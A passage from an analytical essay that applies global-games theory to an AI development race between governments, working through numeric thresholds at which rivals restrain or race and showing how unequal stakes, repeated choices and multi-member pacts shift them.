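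| True danger level (σ = 5) | Both restrain | Exactly one restrains | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | under 1% | 4% | 96% |
| 35 | 3% | 27% | 71% |
| 40 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 45 | 71% | 27% | 3% |
| 50 | 96% | 4% | under 1% |

When the danger is 40, one government restrains alone in half of all cases and gets a payoff of −50, while its rival races and gets −10. In the model, the rival would have stopped if its reading of the danger had been slightly higher, but an observer might conclude that it had never meant to cooperate.

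Each government would be better off if both kept a promise to restrain above 20. The threshold of 40 applies when the governments choose once, at the same time, with no agreement between them. Morris and Shin treat such results as a benchmark and note that repeated dealings and institutions often let players do better.

### Why better private evidence does not help

The threshold, G + L, does not depend on σ, so more accurate science on each side leaves it unchanged while narrowing the band of danger levels in which one government may stop and the other race. When σ is 1, the table's percentages for danger levels of 30 and 35 apply at 38 and 39 instead. At a danger level of 30, two governments with nearly perfect evidence are therefore more certain to race than two with rough evidence.

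This is odd, because joint restraint at 30 would be stable again if there were no error at all. The difference lies in what each government can believe about the other's beliefs. At a danger level of 30, restraining is worthwhile only for a government that is more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will restrain. As with the two investors, smaller errors only lengthen the chain of beliefs about beliefs. With σ at 0.1 and both readings at 30, each government is at least 99 per cent confident that the danger is above 20, at least 99 per cent confident that the other is that confident, and so on for thirty layers.

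Morris and Shin, drawing on work by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, show that a finite chain is not enough. To be certain of supporting joint restraint at 30, the governments would need an endless chain of beliefs, each held with at least 75 per cent confidence. Private readings with a flat prior never produce an endless chain at any confidence above 50 per cent, however small the errors. A government with the lowest reading in any proposed "safe" range always sees a 50 per cent chance that its rival's reading is lower still, so it cannot be 75 per cent confident that its rival's reading is also in the range.

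Racing at 30 survives because 25 per cent confidence is enough for it, and private evidence can supply that much at every layer.

### The general theorem

Carlsson and van Damme's two-player theorem also covers games with unequal payoffs. As the errors in the players' observations shrink, the players choose the risk-dominant outcome, or the only Nash equilibrium if the actual game has just one. This result does not depend on the exact shape of the error distribution.

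As Morris and Shin summarize it, the theorem requires the distribution of possible payoffs to be smooth and not to rule any payoffs out. The errors must have a smooth distribution, stay within some limit and be independent of the true payoffs. For each choice, the possible games must also include some in which that choice is dominant, since otherwise the process of ruling out choices cannot start. Normally distributed errors can be arbitrarily large, so the theorem as Morris and Shin state it does not cover the running example, but the elimination argument proves the result for that example directly.

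Harsanyi and Selten's test for risk dominance, which van Damme and Carlsson use for two-player games, compares what each player would lose by abandoning each outcome alone. The outcome with the larger product of the two players' losses is risk-dominant. At a danger level of 30, a government that abandons joint restraint goes from 0 to −5 and loses 5, while one that abandons joint racing goes from −30 to −45 and loses 15. The products are 25 and 225, so joint racing is risk-dominant. At 50 the losses are 15 and 5, so joint restraint is risk-dominant. At 40 the two losses are equal.

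In *Monotone Global Games*, Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2018) later weakened the conditions. They proved that one dominance region is enough to settle behaviour across a range of states that overlaps it, provided the choice that is dominant in that region remains risk-dominant across the range. They describe the process as contagion, in which a choice that is dominant in some states "infects" behaviour in nearby states where it is not.

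In the worst case from the previous section, a lone racer brings all the danger. Racing is still dominant at low danger levels, and the contagion still spreads upwards from there, so when the errors are small both governments race at danger levels below 40. Restraining is never dominant, so no contagion spreads downwards from high danger levels. Above 40, both governments could stop, or both could race for ever. So if the first very powerful system decides everything, private evidence can make a race certain at moderate danger but cannot make restraint certain at any level of danger.

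### Other doubts, other outcomes

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, accept that small doubts usually leave each player with a single reasonable choice, but object that the choice depends on which doubts the players have. If a game leaves several choices reasonable, then for each of them, some tiny change in the players' beliefs makes it the only reasonable one.

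They illustrate this by reworking Rubinstein's electronic mail game, and their version also fits the running example. Suppose the danger level is 36, where joint restraint is stable but racing is risk-dominant, and both governments initially think 36 and 10 equally likely. Government A then learns the true level, and its computer automatically sends government B a message if the level is 36. B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

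If the danger is 10, A races. If B receives nothing, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the danger is 10, so it races. If A has sent its message and heard nothing back, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the message never arrived, in which case B will race, so A races too, although it knows that the danger is 36. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so both governments race however many messages get through.

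If the danger level of 10 is replaced with 70, the outcome reverses. A restrains at 70, and B restrains if it hears nothing. If A has heard nothing back, it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that B will restrain. At a danger level of 36, A needs to be only 60 per cent confident that B will restrain, so it restrains too. Both governments therefore restrain however many messages get through.

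After ten messages, the governments in both stories know that the danger is 36, know that the other knows, and so on for many layers. The stories differ only in the alternative that the governments once thought possible, yet both governments race in one story and both stop in the other. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a researcher who can check only finitely many layers of belief cannot justify ruling out any reasonable choice.

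This suggests that rival governments' earlier beliefs about the danger matter as well as the current evidence. Two governments that learn the danger is moderate could stop if they once thought AI might be overwhelmingly dangerous, but race if they once thought it safe. A flat prior gives both extremes equal weight, so the contagion from each side meets at a point between them.

Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, call an equilibrium robust if every nearby game has an equilibrium that produces almost the same behaviour. A game counts as nearby if, before any evidence arrives, its payoffs are almost certain to be those of the original game. They found that a typical two-player, two-choice game has exactly one robust equilibrium. If the game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, the robust one is the risk-dominant one.

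Changing the numbers in the message story shows why. Suppose the alternative to 36, whether 10 or 70, starts with only a 1 per cent chance, and each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. A government that hears nothing back then thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that its last message never arrived. At a danger level of 36, a government races if it sees at least a 40 per cent chance that its rival will race, so that fear still spreads from one message to the next. Restraint does not spread, because a government restrains only if it is at least 60 per cent confident that its rival will too.

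Kajii and Morris's test is reassuring only if the governments began almost certain of the danger level, which is hard to believe of AI. Weinstein and Yildiz similarly argue that the test suits situations where everyone's beliefs developed from a known starting stage, which two secretive governments don't share. But Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argued that Weinstein and Yildiz's own test is often needlessly demanding, because it relaxes everything that the players might commonly know about the payoffs. If the governments commonly know, for example, that stopping alone is never better than racing too, then racing is always a reasonable reply to a rival that races, and no change in beliefs can make restraint the only reasonable choice.

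The threshold of G + L is therefore best treated as the prediction for two governments with no special reason to fear one extreme more than the other. Evidence about what they feared earlier is a good reason to adjust it.

### When the two sides distrust each other's evidence

The assumption of a flat prior matters little when the errors are small. Morris and Shin prove that with any smooth prior, the threshold converges to the flat-prior threshold as the errors shrink, because a government with an accurate reading considers only a narrow range of danger levels, over which any smooth prior is nearly flat. When the errors are large, a shared prior acts like public evidence and can move the threshold a long way.

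The threshold also stays the same if one government has much better scientists, as long as both know it. Each side still expects the other's reading to be centred on its own, with a spread that combines both sides' errors, so a government whose reading is exactly at the threshold thinks the other's is equally likely to be above or below it.

Disagreement about the errors does far more damage. Suppose each government believes that its rival's scientists are complacent and produce readings 5 too low on average, and each knows that the other thinks this. A government at its threshold then puts the chance that its rival's reading is lower than its own at 76 per cent. With σ at 5, the threshold rises from 40 to about 50. If the science improves while the suspicion remains, restraint becomes harder, because the threshold climbs towards 60, the danger level at which a government would stop even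 if it were sure that its rival would race. If each government instead thought the other slightly more alarmed than itself, both would stop at about 30.

Global games drop the assumption that the facts are common knowledge, but they still assume common knowledge of how each side's evidence comes about. Morris and Shin concede that this is hard to defend as a literal description, and defend it instead as a manageable way to produce realistic layers of beliefs about the other side's beliefs. That is a fair reason to use the model, but it doesn't justify treating its threshold as exact.

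The governments may also be unsure how far the truth is likely to be from what everyone expected. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give an example of this kind with two investors. A good reading makes investing the one reasonable choice only if investing is risk-dominant and the reading is well above what the investors expected, or if the reading is extremely good in its own right. After smaller surprises, more than one choice remains reasonable. If the same holds for AI, two governments might keep racing from habit as worrying evidence builds up gradually, at danger levels where a sudden shock would stop them both.

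### Leaders who do not reason in rounds

No head of government works through eight rounds of "my rival knows that I know". But with σ at 5, a government with a reading of 30 needs only two rounds to conclude that it should race. With σ at 1 it needs seven, because each round moves the boundary by a smaller step. So the prediction requires leaders with the best evidence to reason through the most rounds.

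Morris and Shin argue that governments can make the same choices without reasoning this way. They describe a shortcut they call Laplacian, after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who advised treating unknown possibilities as equally likely. A government estimates the danger from its own reading, assumes that its rival is as likely to race as to restrain, and picks the better choice. At a reading of 30, restraining is worth −22.5 on average and racing is worth −17.5, so it races. At 50, restraining is worth −27.5 and racing −32.5, so it restrains. The assumption of even odds is wrong at both readings. At 50, for example, the rival will almost certainly restrain. But the shortcut leads to the same choice as the full argument at every reading.

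This shows that simple reasoning can produce the threshold, though leaders might prefer other simple rules. A planner who always assumes the worst of the rival will race until the reading reaches 60, while one who assumes that the rival will do whatever is best for both will stop at 20. Van Damme and Carlsson cited experiments in which people often failed to reach the better outcome, but learning which rule people tend to follow requires a closer study of how they play these games.

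## Adjusting for unequal rivals, arms and repeated choices

The threshold of 40 applies when two governments have identical stakes and choose only once. Inequality between the rivals, arms and repeated choices all change it, sometimes in unexpected directions.

### When one government has more to lose

Suppose government A keeps the stakes used so far, with G at 10 and L at 30, but government B would lose 50 by being left behind, perhaps because hostile neighbours would exploit its weakness. Harsanyi and Selten's test still gives the answer when the errors in the readings are small. Both governments restrain if the product of their losses from racing alone is larger than the product of their losses from restraining alone.

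Racing against a restrained rival costs a government θ/2 − G, and restraining against a racing one costs it L − θ/2. The two products are equal when

(θ/2 − 10)(θ/2 − 10) = (30 − θ/2)(50 − θ/2),

which gives a danger level of about 46.7. Both governments now switch there, although A's own payoffs have not changed. At a danger level of 43, say, B is too afraid of being left behind to restrain, and A knows it.

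At the threshold, A will restrain if it sees a one-third chance that B will, while B needs a two-thirds chance that A will. A therefore restrains on slightly weaker evidence. With σ at 5, A switches to restraint at a reading of 45.8 and B at 48.4. With σ at 1, they switch at 46.5 and 47.1.

Two governments that both had an L of 50 would switch at 60, so A's low L affects the shared threshold more than B's high L does. However high B's L is, B can rely on A to stop once the danger passes 60, because A would then stop even if B raced. Raising B's L to 300 lifts the shared threshold only to 57.4, far below the 310 at which two governments with an L of 300 would switch.

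The obvious way to help is to reassure the more frightened government. The arithmetic points the other way:

| Change to the stakes | Threshold for both governments |
|---|---|
| None (A's L is 30, B's is 50) | 46.7 |
| Cut B's L from 50 to 40 | 44 |
| Cut A's L from 30 to 20 | 36 |
| Cut either government's G from 10 to 0 | 42.9 |

Reassuring A works about four times as well as reassuring B. It lowers the danger level at which A would stop alone from 60 to 40, and B follows because it can count on A.

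The rule applies only if both governments are in a coordination game. In Roussel and colleagues' Subversion, for example, the laggard always races, so the products do not affect the outcome.

### Temptation and fear in a repeated choice

A government that restrains this year can restrain again next year, so racing also gives up any benefits of a lasting pact. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) includes this loss in a model of war. The version published in 2010 has the same main results.

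Two armed groups decide in every period whether to stay peaceful or attack. If both stay peaceful, each earns π and the choice comes round again. If either attacks, war begins, there are no more choices, and each group gets a lump sum that depends on who struck first:

| | The other stays peaceful | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful | π, then choose again | S |
| Attack | F | W |

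Striking first is better than fighting on equal terms, which is better than suffering a surprise attack, so F > W > S. The groups discount the future by a factor δ, so a payoff of 1 next period is worth δ today. Permanent peace, which gives π each period, is then worth π/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9 and π is 10, it is worth 100.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel distinguish two motives for attacking. The predatory motive, or temptation, is the gain from attacking a rival that always stays peaceful, F − π/(1 − δ). The preemptive motive, or fear, is the gain from attacking a rival that is itself attacking, W − S.

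Let F = 100, W = 50, S = 20 and δ = 0.9. When the value of peace is common knowledge, peace can last if permanent peace is worth at least 100, so π must be at least 10. Nobody expects a surprise attack during such a peace, so whether it can last depends only on the temptation to attack, not on what a victim would suffer.

In the other version of the model, the value of peace fluctuates from one period to the next, and each group sees the current value with a small private error before it chooses. Chassang and Padró i Miquel then let both the errors and the fluctuations shrink towards nothing. Peace survives only if it passes the product test, with permanent peace as the reward for staying peaceful together. For two equal groups, the test becomes

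π/(1 − δ) − F > W − S.

With these numbers, 10π − 100 must be greater than 30, so π must be more than 13. If π is 12, permanent peace is worth 120 and a surprise attack is worth only 100. But a group that thinks the other is equally likely to attack or stay peaceful expects 70 from staying peaceful and 75 from attacking, so it attacks. If π is 14, the same group expects 80 from staying peaceful and still expects 75 from attacking, so it stays peaceful.

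The same calculation gave the governments their threshold of 40. Racing alone corresponds to a surprise attack, θ/2 − G replaces π/(1 − δ) − F, and L − θ/2 replaces W − S.

Impatience raises both minimums. If δ is 0.8 and the war payoffs stay the same, peace must be worth at least 20 a period under common knowledge and more than 26 with private signals. Expecting the race to end soon has much the same effect, as in the RAND study's repeated version.

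Lasting peace becomes possible at 13, but it isn't certain above that value. Since S is always smaller than W, a group that expects an attack does better by attacking, however valuable peace is. Permanent hostility is therefore an equilibrium at every value of π, with or without private signals. The same is true of two governments when one of them racing alone creates the full danger.

### Weapons, unequal strength and late help

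When both groups acquire more weapons, war becomes worse for everyone, including a group that strikes first, so striking first is less tempting. Under common knowledge, more weapons therefore always make peace easier to sustain. Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that with private signals, more weapons can make peace harder to sustain, because they may hurt the victim of a surprise attack more than anyone else. If new weapons lowered F from 100 to 90, W from 50 to 40 and S from 20 to −10, the minimum value of peace needed to sustain it would fall from 10 to 9 under common knowledge but rise from 13 to 14 with private signals.

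When weapons are so destructive that war would ruin both sides whoever started it, neither temptation nor fear gives a reason to strike. Chassang and Padró i Miquel used this to explain why nuclear weapons seem to have helped keep the superpowers from fighting each other directly, while semi-automatic guns have fuelled civil wars in Africa.

A higher θ makes racing alone less attractive and never makes restraining alone worse relative to joining the race, so more danger from AI itself does not have the effect that guns have in this model. Military uses of AI could. Suppose new AI-enabled weapons cut G from 10 to 5, because a lone racer would expect retaliation, but raised L from 30 to 45, because a country caught restraining could be disarmed. Joint restraint would become stable at a danger level of 10 instead of 20, but the threshold would rise from 40 to 50. An analyst who asked only whether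 a pact could hold in principle would wrongly conclude that the weapons had improved the prospects for restraint.

Unequal strength also has a mixed effect. Under common knowledge it always makes peace harder, since the stronger group has more to gain by attacking. With private signals it can help, because a much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one loses a war whether or not it strikes first. Suppose inequality gives the stronger group an F of 110 and a preemptive motive of only 10, and the weaker group an F of 80 and a preemptive motive of 5. The minimum value of peace rises from 10 to 11 under common knowledge, but falls from 13 to about 11.2 with private signals. The weaker group must still be able to do enough damage to deter an attack.

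This carries over to AI only if the leader is so far ahead that the laggard could not catch up by racing. A lead of that size would shrink L for both sides. A moderate lead might raise L, since a leader that pauses could lose its position and a laggard that pauses could lose its only chance to catch up.

The result on intervention is probably the most useful for AI policy. If outsiders promise to stop any war after a delay and impose a settlement, war becomes more likely under common knowledge, because a shorter war is a weaker punishment for starting one. With private signals, the promise also limits what the victim of a surprise attack can lose.

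To see both effects, suppose a lone attacker earns 28 in the first period of a war and 8 in each later one, while each group in a simultaneous war earns 5 a period and a victim earns 2. At a δ of 0.9, the totals are still 100, 50 and 20. If outsiders end the war after one period with a settlement worth 9 a period to each side, the attacker's total rises to 109, which raises the minimum value of peace under common knowledge from 10 to 10.9. But W − S shrinks from 30 to 3, and the minimum with private signals falls from 13 to 11.2.

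The closest counterpart for AI is a guarantee to a country that restrains while its rival races. Allies might promise to help it catch up, or a treaty might entitle it to a share of the rival's technology. Such a promise could also make racing more tempting, because the racer would face a milder reaction. Suppose the promise raised G from 10 to 12 and cut L from 30 to 20. Joint restraint would then be stable only above 24, up from 20, but the threshold would fall from 40 to 32.

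Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that if a victim's position keeps getting worse relative to the attacker's, even intervention far in the future helps, though earlier intervention helps more. If victims can recover by fighting back, only early help is worth promising. A self-reinforcing AI lead would fit the first case, so a guarantee could be valuable even if it took years to deliver. Its weak point is credibility, because few outsiders could compel the United States or China to share anything.

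### When fear makes a rival give way

Reducing a government's fear that its rival will race helps only where that fear makes the government race too. In a game of chicken, a government that expects its rival to race gives way. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, worked out which of these two responses should appear in a dispute over territory.

Each side can leave the existing division alone or claim a larger share, and it cannot withdraw a claim. If only one side makes a claim, the other may concede or fight. If both make claims, they fight. Each side knows how much making a claim would hurt it at home and abroad, but not how much making one would hurt its rival. A side that makes a claim asks for the most that its rival would concede without a war, so war breaks out only when both make claims.

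Baliga and Sjöström found that the choices reinforce each other, as in a coordination game, when the losses from war are small enough and the advantage of striking first is large enough. Otherwise, they offset each other, as in chicken. Suppose the whole territory is worth 1 to each of two equal sides and the value of any smaller share is its square root, so that half is worth about 0.71. If each side would lose more than about 0.21 from war, the game is chicken. If each would lose 0.1, it is a coordination game only if striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50 per cent to at least 79 per cent.

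A first-mover advantage raises both G, what a side gains by acting alone, and L, what it loses if the other acts alone. L rises faster because a side values the land it already holds more than the same amount of extra land. If the sides cared more about winning the whole territory than about keeping their half, perhaps for national prestige, the choices would always offset each other. Leaders who regard AI supremacy as a single prize that cannot be shared may therefore be playing a game closer to chicken than to a coordination game.

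The finding that costly wars lead to chicken does not transfer so easily, because in this model a side that makes no claim can always avoid war by conceding, whereas a government that restrains cannot avoid a catastrophe caused by its rival. If the danger arose only when both raced, the running example would turn into chicken at danger levels above 30. Baliga and Sjöström noted that if players feared surprise attacks that led automatically to conflict, their choices could reinforce each other even when conflict was very costly.

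Their analysis of defences is more relevant to AI. A defence that reduces a government's losses in a war makes that government readier to fight. In chicken this is an advantage, because the rival backs down. When choices reinforce each other and war would be very damaging, the defence frightens the rival into making a claim of its own, so the government does better to build less of it.

For governments, this problem depends on what the defence protects against. If A hardens its power grid and hospitals so that an AI catastrophe would do it half as much harm, and B does not, A becomes more willing to race, B knows this, and the threshold for both rises from 40 to about 53. If A instead protects its military networks so that a more advanced rival could do less damage, cutting its L from 30 to 20, the threshold falls to about 33, even though a budget would list both measures as defence against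 AI.

Baliga and Sjöström also examined a rising power gaining on an established one. Growing strength makes the rising power bolder and the established one more cautious. If the established power starts out much stronger, or holds a share of territory that matches its greater strength, a small shift in power towards its rival makes war more likely. Once the rising power is strong enough, further gains make war less likely, because the established power would rather concede. If competition over AI resembles this contest over territory, the period when a laggard is catching up could be more dangerous than either a wide gap or an established new order.

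### What each year's choice reveals

The threshold for a single year depends on what the governments expect in later years. Suppose keeping a pact this year would leave each government 15 better off in later years than a race would. A government that races while its rival restrains then loses an extra 15, and the threshold falls from 40 to 25. If both expect the pact to collapse next year anyway, they have little to preserve and the threshold stays near 40. At a danger level of 35, governments that expect the pact to last will keep it and governments that expect it to collapse will race, so either expectation can be self-fulfilling.

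Chassang (2010) found in *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games* that private information narrows the range of equilibria in repeated games of this kind but does not leave only one, as it does in one-off games with two players and two choices. The minimum of 13 in the war model depends on the most hopeful expectation, that peace will last for ever.

Repetition can also discourage a first move. Baliga and Sjöström extend their territorial model to two rounds of bargaining, with the second starting from the outcome of the first. A side that loses land in the first round has more to gain and less to lose from making a claim in the second. In their example, each side makes a claim 20 per cent of the time in a single round, but never in the first of two rounds if it cares enough about the second. A country that pulled ahead in AI could likewise expect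 its rival to race harder afterwards, which would reduce G. This argument fails if the first decisive lead would end the competition.

A reputation for restraint, built over years of keeping pacts, may be of little use to a government if one breakdown would start a race that nobody could stop. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games in which the players' own actions affect whether the game ends for good. It finds that permanent exit can make a reputation worthless even to a patient player whose every action the others can see, although a reputation can still be valuable under certain conditions.

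The governments also learn about the danger from each other's choices, and the model may then no longer give the single prediction that private evidence produced. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models a crowd of people who can attack a regime, such as a fixed exchange rate or a dictatorship, in any period until it falls. The regime falls if the share of people attacking equals or exceeds its strength, which each person estimates with a private error. An attacker gains 1 − c if the regime falls and loses c if it does not.

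The first period has only one outcome under conditions that give a one-off game a single equilibrium. If c is 0.4 and private information is very accurate, almost everyone attacks a regime with a strength below 0.6, and almost nobody attacks a stronger one. But if the regime survives, it becomes common knowledge that it is not extremely weak. Nobody would then attack if they expected everyone else to refrain, so from the second period on there is always an equilibrium with no further attacks.

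Angeletos and colleagues found that no further attack follows the first if people initially thought the regime weak. If they initially thought it strong enough, the first attack was too small to reveal much, and new private information eventually makes another attack possible, though never inevitable. Equilibria then differ in the number and timing of attacks, and phases in which no attack can occur alternate with phases in which one is possible. An observer who knew the regime's exact strength might be able to predict whether it would survive, but not when people would attack it.

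Something similar can happen to two governments that observe each other's choices. Suppose the true danger level is 42 and their readings are never off by more than 5. In the first year both scientific teams get readings of 39, so both governments race. Each can then infer that the other's reading was below 40, and it becomes common knowledge that the danger is below 45. Racing is the best reply to a racing rival at any danger level below 60, so the race can continue even if both sides later learn that the danger is almost exactly 42. Both would have restrained if they had had that better evidence when they first chose.

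Luck can also favor restraint. If the true danger level is 37 but both governments' first readings are 41, both restrain, and it becomes common knowledge that the danger is above 35. They can then keep restraining even after getting better evidence that would have led them to race had they seen it first. Early choices matter most when the danger is close to the threshold.

These histories constrain the governments only while the danger stays the same, and each new generation of AI systems may change it. When Angeletos and colleagues allowed a regime's strength to change over time, a bad enough shock could make an attack inevitable again. The equivalent here would be an advance in AI that might push the danger above 60, where each government would stop even if the other raced. Neither could then be sure that its rival would keep racing, and the reasoning that extends restraint from high danger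 levels to lower ones could start again.

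## Adding more states and companies to the pact

Two governments that agree to restrain must still worry about a third state, or about companies that could build the same systems elsewhere. With more parties, each must guess how many others will comply. How much that guess matters depends on how many defectors the pact can survive. Economists first worked out this problem for currency crises.

### Why a currency falls when it does

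Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, considered a government that holds its exchange rate above the level the market would set. Defending the rate costs more when the economy is weak and when more speculators bet against the currency. The government gives up once the cost exceeds what the fixed rate is worth to it. Each speculator is too small to affect the outcome alone and can pay a fee to bet against the currency. The speculator profits if the government gives up and the currency falls far enough, but loses the fee if the government holds firm.

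If the economy is very weak, the government gives up the fixed exchange rate even if nobody attacks. If it is very strong, the currency would fall too little for a speculator to recover the fee. In between, the currency is "ripe for attack" and falls only if enough speculators attack. When everyone knows exactly how strong the economy is, attack and calm are both stable outcomes in this range, so the model cannot explain when a crisis starts. This matters because Europe's fixed exchange rates had been ripe for attack for at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own crisis.

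Morris and Shin then gave each speculator a private reading of the economy's strength with a small error. Attacking becomes more attractive as more speculators attack. Suppose everyone attacks on readings below some level, and consider a speculator whose reading is exactly at that level. This speculator is certain to gain from attacking if the level is very low and certain to lose if it is very high, and the gain falls steadily in between. The gain is therefore zero at only one level, and Morris and Shin proved that no other pattern of attacks is stable.

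*Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) gives the exact switching point for a simpler version of the game. An attack costs t and pays 1 if it succeeds. It succeeds if the share of speculators attacking is at least as large as the regime's strength, as in the game that Angeletos and colleagues extended over several periods. The same game fits a coup, in which each officer must guess how many others will join.

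A speculator whose reading is exactly at the switching point expects the others to attack if their readings are lower. The share who attack equals the percentile of the speculator's own error. If 80 per cent of errors are smaller than this speculator's, 80 per cent of the others have lower readings. With a flat prior, the reading gives no information about its error, so every percentile is equally likely. *Global Games I*, a set of lecture slides by Oyama (2023), gives a short proof. The speculator therefore thinks that every share of attackers from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, and that a regime of strength s falls with probability 1 − s. Attacking breaks even when 1 − s = t, so regimes weaker than 1 − t fall.

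The 1998 paper got this step wrong by giving the speculator at the switching point an even chance of success, which is right for two players but not for many. Morris and Shin later credited Frank Heinemann with the correction. The error affected one of the paper's policy conclusions, that speculators' combined wealth hardly matters when their readings are accurate. Under the corrected formula, greater wealth makes a collapse more likely because a smaller share of speculators can break the currency.

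### Pacts that ask for too much

The same mathematics describes a pact if we replace attacking with joining, and the regime's strength with the share of parties that must join for the pact to hold. Suppose joining costs 0.3, each member gains 1 if the pact holds, and staying out yields nothing. When the parties' readings of the requirement are accurate, pacts that need up to 70 per cent participation hold and those that need more collapse. A pact that needs 80 per cent collapses even though every member would be 0.7 better off if all joined, because a party at the switching point sees only a 20 per cent chance that enough others will join.

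When the pact fails, it falls far short of the participation it needs. If the errors in parties' estimates of that requirement have a standard deviation of 0.1, a party joins when its estimate is below about 75 per cent. About 94 per cent of the parties then join a pact that needs 60 per cent, but only about 32 per cent join one that needs 80 per cent. An observer might blame the second result on indifference, although the parties value the pact just as much in both cases.

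Lowering the requirement can therefore do more than its direct effect. In their survey, Morris and Shin found that when readings are accurate, extra foreign reserves protect a currency only by discouraging attacks, so the central bank hardly has to spend them. A pact's equivalent might be a fund that compensates members for defections, or a shared research programme that keeps them close to the frontier. If either cut the requirement from 75 to 65 per cent, almost everyone would join and the members would rarely need it.

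The analogy is weakest in requiring that only members receive the benefit of 1. If a pact prevents an AI catastrophe, countries and companies outside it are safe too. A small company that added almost nothing to the danger would do better by staying out, whatever it expected the others to do. A pact with many small members therefore needs to offer them something exclusive, such as access to chips or markets. Large members need less of this because their own restraint removes a noticeable part of the danger, as it does in the running example.

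### When one defector is enough

Now suppose a small group of governments, each with the running example's stakes, where G is 10 and L is 30. The pact protects a member only if every other member keeps it. One racer does as much harm to the rest as the single rival did in the two-government game, and further racers add nothing. Restraining is still better than racing by

θ/2 − 10 − 20q,

but q is now the probability that at least one other member races.

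With three members, a government whose reading is exactly at the threshold has no idea whether it has the highest, the middle or the lowest of the three readings. It gives each a one-third chance, so it is equally likely that none, one or both of the others will restrain. Both restrain only if its own reading is the lowest. That makes q two-thirds and the threshold about 46.7. With n members, the chance of having the lowest reading is 1/n, so the threshold is

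20 + 40·(1 − 1/n).

For two members this gives the familiar 40. The middle column of the table shows how it rises:

| Members | Threshold if one racer brings 50% of the danger | Threshold if one racer brings 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 46.7 | 63.6 |
| 5 | 52 | 100 |
| 10 | 56 | 156 |

In the middle column, the threshold approaches 60 as the group grows, so a very large pact of this kind leads almost nobody to stop who would not have stopped alone. Joint restraint is still stable from 20 upwards, regardless of the pact's size.

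The last column is more worrying. With two governments, the share of the danger that a lone racer brings made little difference to the threshold. In a larger group, a member at the threshold expects that somebody else will probably race. If that one racer brings 90 per cent of the danger, the member's own restraint removes only the remaining 10 per cent. If each member would lose 400 in a catastrophe, a group of ten would stop racing only once the chance of catastrophe reached 39 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a group of two.

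Adding members also makes full compliance less likely at a given distance above the threshold, because every member's reading has to be high enough. With σ at 5 and the danger 10 above the threshold, two members both restrain 96 per cent of the time, but ten members all restrain only 79 per cent.

These results come from the rule that one defector ruins everything, not from the number of members itself. If the harm were proportional to the share of other members who raced, a government at the threshold would expect half of the others to race, and the threshold would stay at 40 at any group size. A ten-member pact would also have a threshold of 40 if it could survive four of a government's nine partners racing, and a threshold of 52 if it could survive only one.

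Whether to add a member to a pact depends partly on whether that member could break it. If only three states can build the most advanced systems, making the pact conditional on seven others complying raises the threshold for restraint without making anyone safer. Leaving out one of the three would be worse, since the other two would be holding back while the third raced. A company too far behind to cause a catastrophe can stay outside without affecting the members' decisions, at least until it catches up.

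### When the quality of the evidence changes the outcome

As with two governments, the threshold in a pact that needs every member does not depend on how accurate each member's scientists are, as long as every member knows how accurate they all are. Exactly one member can have the lowest reading relative to its own threshold, so the members' chances of being that one add up to 100 per cent, whatever their errors look like. Three governments with equal stakes therefore switch from racing to restraining at about 46.7 when the errors are small, even if one has much worse scientists, though that one restrains on slightly weaker evidence.

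This rule also works when the stakes are unequal. If one of the three would lose 50 by being left behind and the other two would lose 30 each, the threshold is 52, the danger level at which the confidence each member needs adds up to 100 per cent.

Frankel and colleagues showed that with more players or more choices, the predicted outcome can depend on the kind of errors in the players' private evidence. According to Morris and Shin, it does not when any number of players with identical payoffs choose between two actions, or when two such players choose among three. But it does in an example by Frankel and colleagues with two players and four actions, and in one by Hans Carlsson with two actions and three players whose payoffs differ. So an analyst who lets governments choose among racing, slowing down, pausing the largest projects and stopping altogether cannot count on a prediction that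 holds for every kind of error.

A small change to the running example shows how this happens. Suppose one dominant state and two smaller ones, all with the usual stakes, make a pact that works as long as the dominant state and at least one smaller state keep it. A smaller state can restrain safely if the dominant one does, and the dominant one can restrain safely if either smaller state does.

If the smaller states have much better evidence than the dominant one, their readings are almost identical and they restrain or race together, so two possible partners are no better for the dominant state than one, and the threshold is 40. If the dominant state has much better evidence, the smaller states' errors are independent, so it has two chances of finding a partner. Let u be the probability that a smaller state at its threshold assigns to the dominant state restraining. The dominant state at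 its own threshold then assigns each smaller state a probability of 1 − u of restraining, and the probability that at least one restrains is 1 − u². All three states need the same confidence to restrain, so u = 1 − u², which makes u about 0.62 and the threshold about 35.3.

Each party's stakes are the same in both cases. The dominant state's better evidence lowers the threshold for everyone, including the smaller states, whose own evidence is relatively poor.

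### What a dominant member can do

Corsetti and colleagues studied currency attacks by one large trader and many small ones. They found that the large trader makes the small ones more willing to attack, but that the size of the effect depends on how good the large trader's information is and whether the others see it act first.

In terms of the pact, suppose that joining still costs 0.3 and that a dominant state or developer accounts for 20 or 50 per cent of total participation. Without a dominant member, the strictest pact that holds needs 70 per cent. The table applies their formulas when everyone's readings are accurate but some are much more accurate than others:

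| How the dominant member acts | Strictest pact that holds, 20% share | Strictest pact that holds, 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at the same time, with worse evidence than the rest | 70% | 79% |
| Chooses at the same time, with better evidence | 76% | 85% |
| Visibly joins first, with worse evidence | 76% | 85% |
| Visibly refuses first, with worse evidence | 56% | 35% |
| Visibly joins first, with better evidence | 100% | 100% |
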